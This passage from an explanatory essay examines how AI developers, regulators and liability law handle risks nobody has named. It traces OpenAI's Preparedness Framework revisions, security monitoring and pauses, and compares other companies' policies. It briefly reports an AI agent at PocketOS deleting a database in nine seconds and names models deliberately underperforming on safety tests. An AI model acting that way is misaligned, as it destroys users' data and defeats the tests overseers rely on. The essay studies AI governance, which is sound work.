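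The relevant knowledge is also scattered. A developer knows how its model tends to fail and a customer knows how it will use the model, but neither knows both. In the PocketOS case, Railway's staff knew how deletions worked and Crane knew what the volume held, but nobody had put the two facts together. Reed and colleagues want regulators to divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, with the organisation that uses the AI still primarily responsible. This would give companies a reason to share what they know. It would help less with risks that arise from combining several companies' technology, which Reed and colleagues also describe, because the companies may not have known anything they could share.

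Strict liability partly covers risks nobody has named, because it makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But manufacturers still have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, the European Court of Justice held that the test for the same defence in an earlier directive is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, whatever the industry's usual practice. The court's Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find.

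This answers the question "unknown to whom?" fairly precisely, and it sets a demanding standard for manufacturers. But when the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss. The directive also compensates only individuals, and not for data they use professionally, so PocketOS could not have relied on it.

The gap widens when agents from different organisations deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, shared systems with agreed rules, and open settings such as the public internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A company can switch off its own agents, but it can't switch off thousands of agents run by others when a harmful pattern arises among them. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk, and find some risks that no existing organisation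 is in a position to deal with.

### OpenAI's search for "unknown-unknowns"

OpenAI made the most explicit promise about unnamed risks. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories of catastrophic risk and conceded that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI therefore promised, under the heading "Seeking out unknown-unknowns", to keep searching for new categories. Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, described these unknowns to the US Senate as "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

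OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* presents a public competition as part of this work. The company offered $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten of the best ideas about how people might misuse its models. Like the payments in *Beat the Machine*, the credits paid for knowledge that the company's own staff might lack. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry said that some unknown unknowns would never occur to people "just sitting in the room", so the company also wanted to release models carefully and learn from how people used them.

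The 2023 document also contains a template scorecard, filled in with invented ratings, that has a row for "Unknown Unknowns" rated "low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI sketched tests that could support a rating for each of the four named categories, but it sketched none for unknown unknowns, and it is hard to imagine what such a test would look like. A "low" in that row could mean only that nobody had found anything yet, so a reader could mistake a missing measurement for a reassuring one, as with the thermostat that records a failed reading as zero degrees.

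OpenAI's choice of named categories was more promising. The company described them as a minimal set of "tripwires", meaning that any catastrophe its staff could reasonably envision would require at least one of them. A team that watches for a model's ability to act autonomously doesn't need to predict what the model would do with that ability. This resembles the household circuit breaker, but the tripwires cover only the kinds of catastrophe somebody had envisioned.

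The table shows how the wording changed.

| OpenAI document | Named categories | Provision for unnamed risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | A continual search for "unknown-unknowns" |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Periodic review of the categories |
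| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | A process for identifying "foreseeable and material risks" |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer contains the phrase "unknown unknowns", and its 12-item change log does not list the removal. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. Staff must be able to identify a causal pathway to harm and to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, not currently possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An unknown unknown fails the first two criteria by definition. OpenAI added five "research categories" for capabilities that don't yet qualify, such as deliberately underperforming in safety tests, but these are known unknowns because somebody has named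 them.

The change log records that OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, in which staff were to practise their default response to an emergency at least once a year. The company preferred to test its safeguards by attacking them continuously. This is a good way to find weak safeguards, but it gives staff less practice in responding when one fails.

OpenAI's framework no longer commits the company to a standing search for new kinds of catastrophe, but OpenAI still looks for surprises. It reviews its categories when it learns something significant, and Sheahan's work on unknown misalignments in real-world use dates from January 2026.

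OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU Code and a Californian law. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's 2025 framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the 2025 framework, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a similar category, harmful manipulation, because the Code lists it. An outside list can therefore restore a risk that a company has decided not to track, but only if someone has already named that risk.

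### The framework's fallback in 2026

The 2025 framework has a fallback for dangers that OpenAI has not worked out in detail. If a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must stop developing it further until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule fails closed, since development stops even if nobody has foreseen exactly how the model might do harm. But the rule covers only the three tracked categories. According to the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only cyber capabilities trigger safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

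According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a named risk category with a set threshold. Citing this and the breach of Hugging Face's systems, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September the company was sure Astra had reached that level, and that it required stronger safeguards for the release.

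Cyberattacks were on the list of risks before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Even a complete list of dangers is of limited use without monitoring at the stage where they occur.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because pausing a training run is usually harmless, unlike stopping a car at a junction. The main weakness is speed. The alert itself may take up to 30 minutes, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. The monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing power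 as running the monitored models.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. The nine items dated from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new version. But in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write.

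Under the 2025 criteria, somebody has to describe a danger before the company tracks it, while a safety case requires the team that wants to continue to show why the run is safe. The team's argument covers unnamed dangers if it rests on the model being unable to reach anything valuable, but not if it only goes through a list of dangers one by one.

### What other companies promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU, so any gap in the companies' lists can also end up in legislation.

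Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a separate stage for identifying risks, called "systematic risk identification" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *Frontier safety*, the company also says it will develop the framework as it identifies "new and emerging risks". This commitment is similar to OpenAI's periodic review but falls short of the continual search OpenAI promised in 2023. Like OpenAI's framework, Google DeepMind's relies mainly on capability thresholds, so its safeguards apply to capabilities that somebody has already defined.

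Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on periodic risk reports and includes rules for external review of them. External reviewers can help with unknown unknowns because they know different things from the company's staff, but they have to be free to raise new dangers. A reviewer who only checks the company's assessment of its own list of risks won't find what is missing from it.

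### When the first occurrence is the last

All these arrangements rely heavily on learning from events. Engineers can move a scenario out of area 3 once a car has met it, and Cruise issued its recall after a single incident in which a car dragged a pedestrian. Providers under Article 9 learn from data they collect after release, and OpenAI learns by watching how people use its models. Learning from events works as long as people can recover from the first occurrence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that it cannot work for threats to humanity's survival, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

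Ordinary testing reveals little about such events. Suppose that 1,200 runs in a million involve something new, and that one in 10,000 of these does irreversible damage. The expected number of disasters is then 1,200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.12 per million runs, which means about an 11% chance of at least one. Yet the earlier test log contains only 12 events that happened once, most likely all harmless, so the testers cannot tell a rate of one in 10,000 from a rate of zero.

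Releasing a model to a few users first reduces the damage if harm grows with the number of users, as it does with bad medical advice. It helps much less if a single run could do all the damage. Near misses are more useful because people can learn from them without suffering the full harm. For example, the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause training and tighten its security although no catastrophe had occurred. But nobody can be sure that a smaller incident will come before every catastrophe.

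OpenAI's 2025 criteria partly reflect this, since the company tracks only harms that are immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI also notes that it may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". But the criteria also require an identifiable causal pathway, which excludes irreversible harms that nobody can yet describe, even though these offer the least chance to learn afterwards.

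### One in thirty

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in 30 chance that unforeseen risks of human origin will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within the next hundred years. His estimate is also one in 30 for engineered pandemics, compared with about one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in ten for AI that does not share human goals. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance for unforeseen risks could range from about one in 90 to one in ten.

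The figure is not a measured frequency, and Knight would have classed it as a mere estimate. Good and Turing's method would give zero, because the human record contains no existential catastrophe. The record could not contain one that killed everybody, because no one would have survived to write it down.

Ord argues from history that we should take unforeseen risks seriously. If scientists in 1930 had listed the existential risks of the following hundred years, they would have missed most of those in his book. Nuclear weapons were still 15 years away. This shows that past lists would have had gaps, but it doesn't show that the chance of existential catastrophe from risks missing from today's list is one in 30 rather than one in 300.

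Ord's figure is still useful for comparing priorities. Anyone who spends nothing on unforeseen risks is in effect treating their probability as close to zero, and the figure makes that assumption easier to challenge. It could support spending on the search for new risks, or on things that help in many disasters, such as food reserves. But it can't show which AI system to restrict, because it doesn't identify a specific risk. The "something else" hypothesis was no help to the warehouse robot for the same reason.

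### Could an unnamed risk justify any restriction?

Critics of precaution have a serious objection to acting on dangers that nobody can describe. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $1 billion, and somebody suggests that it might cause an unknown harm of $1,000 trillion. If the developer simply compares expected values, it should withhold the model if the probability of that harm is above one in a million. The developer can't use tests to show that the probability is lower, because nobody knows what to test for. Even if it found a convincing reply, the person who suggested the harm could propose one a thousand times larger.

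The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because restrictions carry risks too. A company that withholds a model might also be withholding the medicine that would have stopped an unforeseen pandemic. If people know nothing about the unknown risks of releasing a model or of withholding it, they have no reason to think that one is bigger than the other.

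This is a good argument against treating the mere possibility of unknown harm as decisive. It is weaker when there is evidence that one option has worse unknowns than the other. An agent whose actions nobody can undo is more dangerous in unforeseen situations than one whose actions staff can reverse the next day. The same is true of a system that acts faster than anyone can intervene, or in conditions very different from its tests. Engineers can check for these features without naming a specific disaster. Railway's 48-hour delay before permanent deletion leaves time to undo a mistake and imposes little burden.

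The objection is also the best defence of OpenAI's 2025 criteria. If staff did not have to identify a causal pathway, anyone on the company's safety advisory group could oppose any release by citing dangers they could not describe. That is a reasonable argument for requiring a pathway before the company restricts a model, but a weak one for dropping the promise to search for unknown risks, since searching restricts nobody. The 2023 competition cost OpenAI at most $250,000 in credits for its own products.
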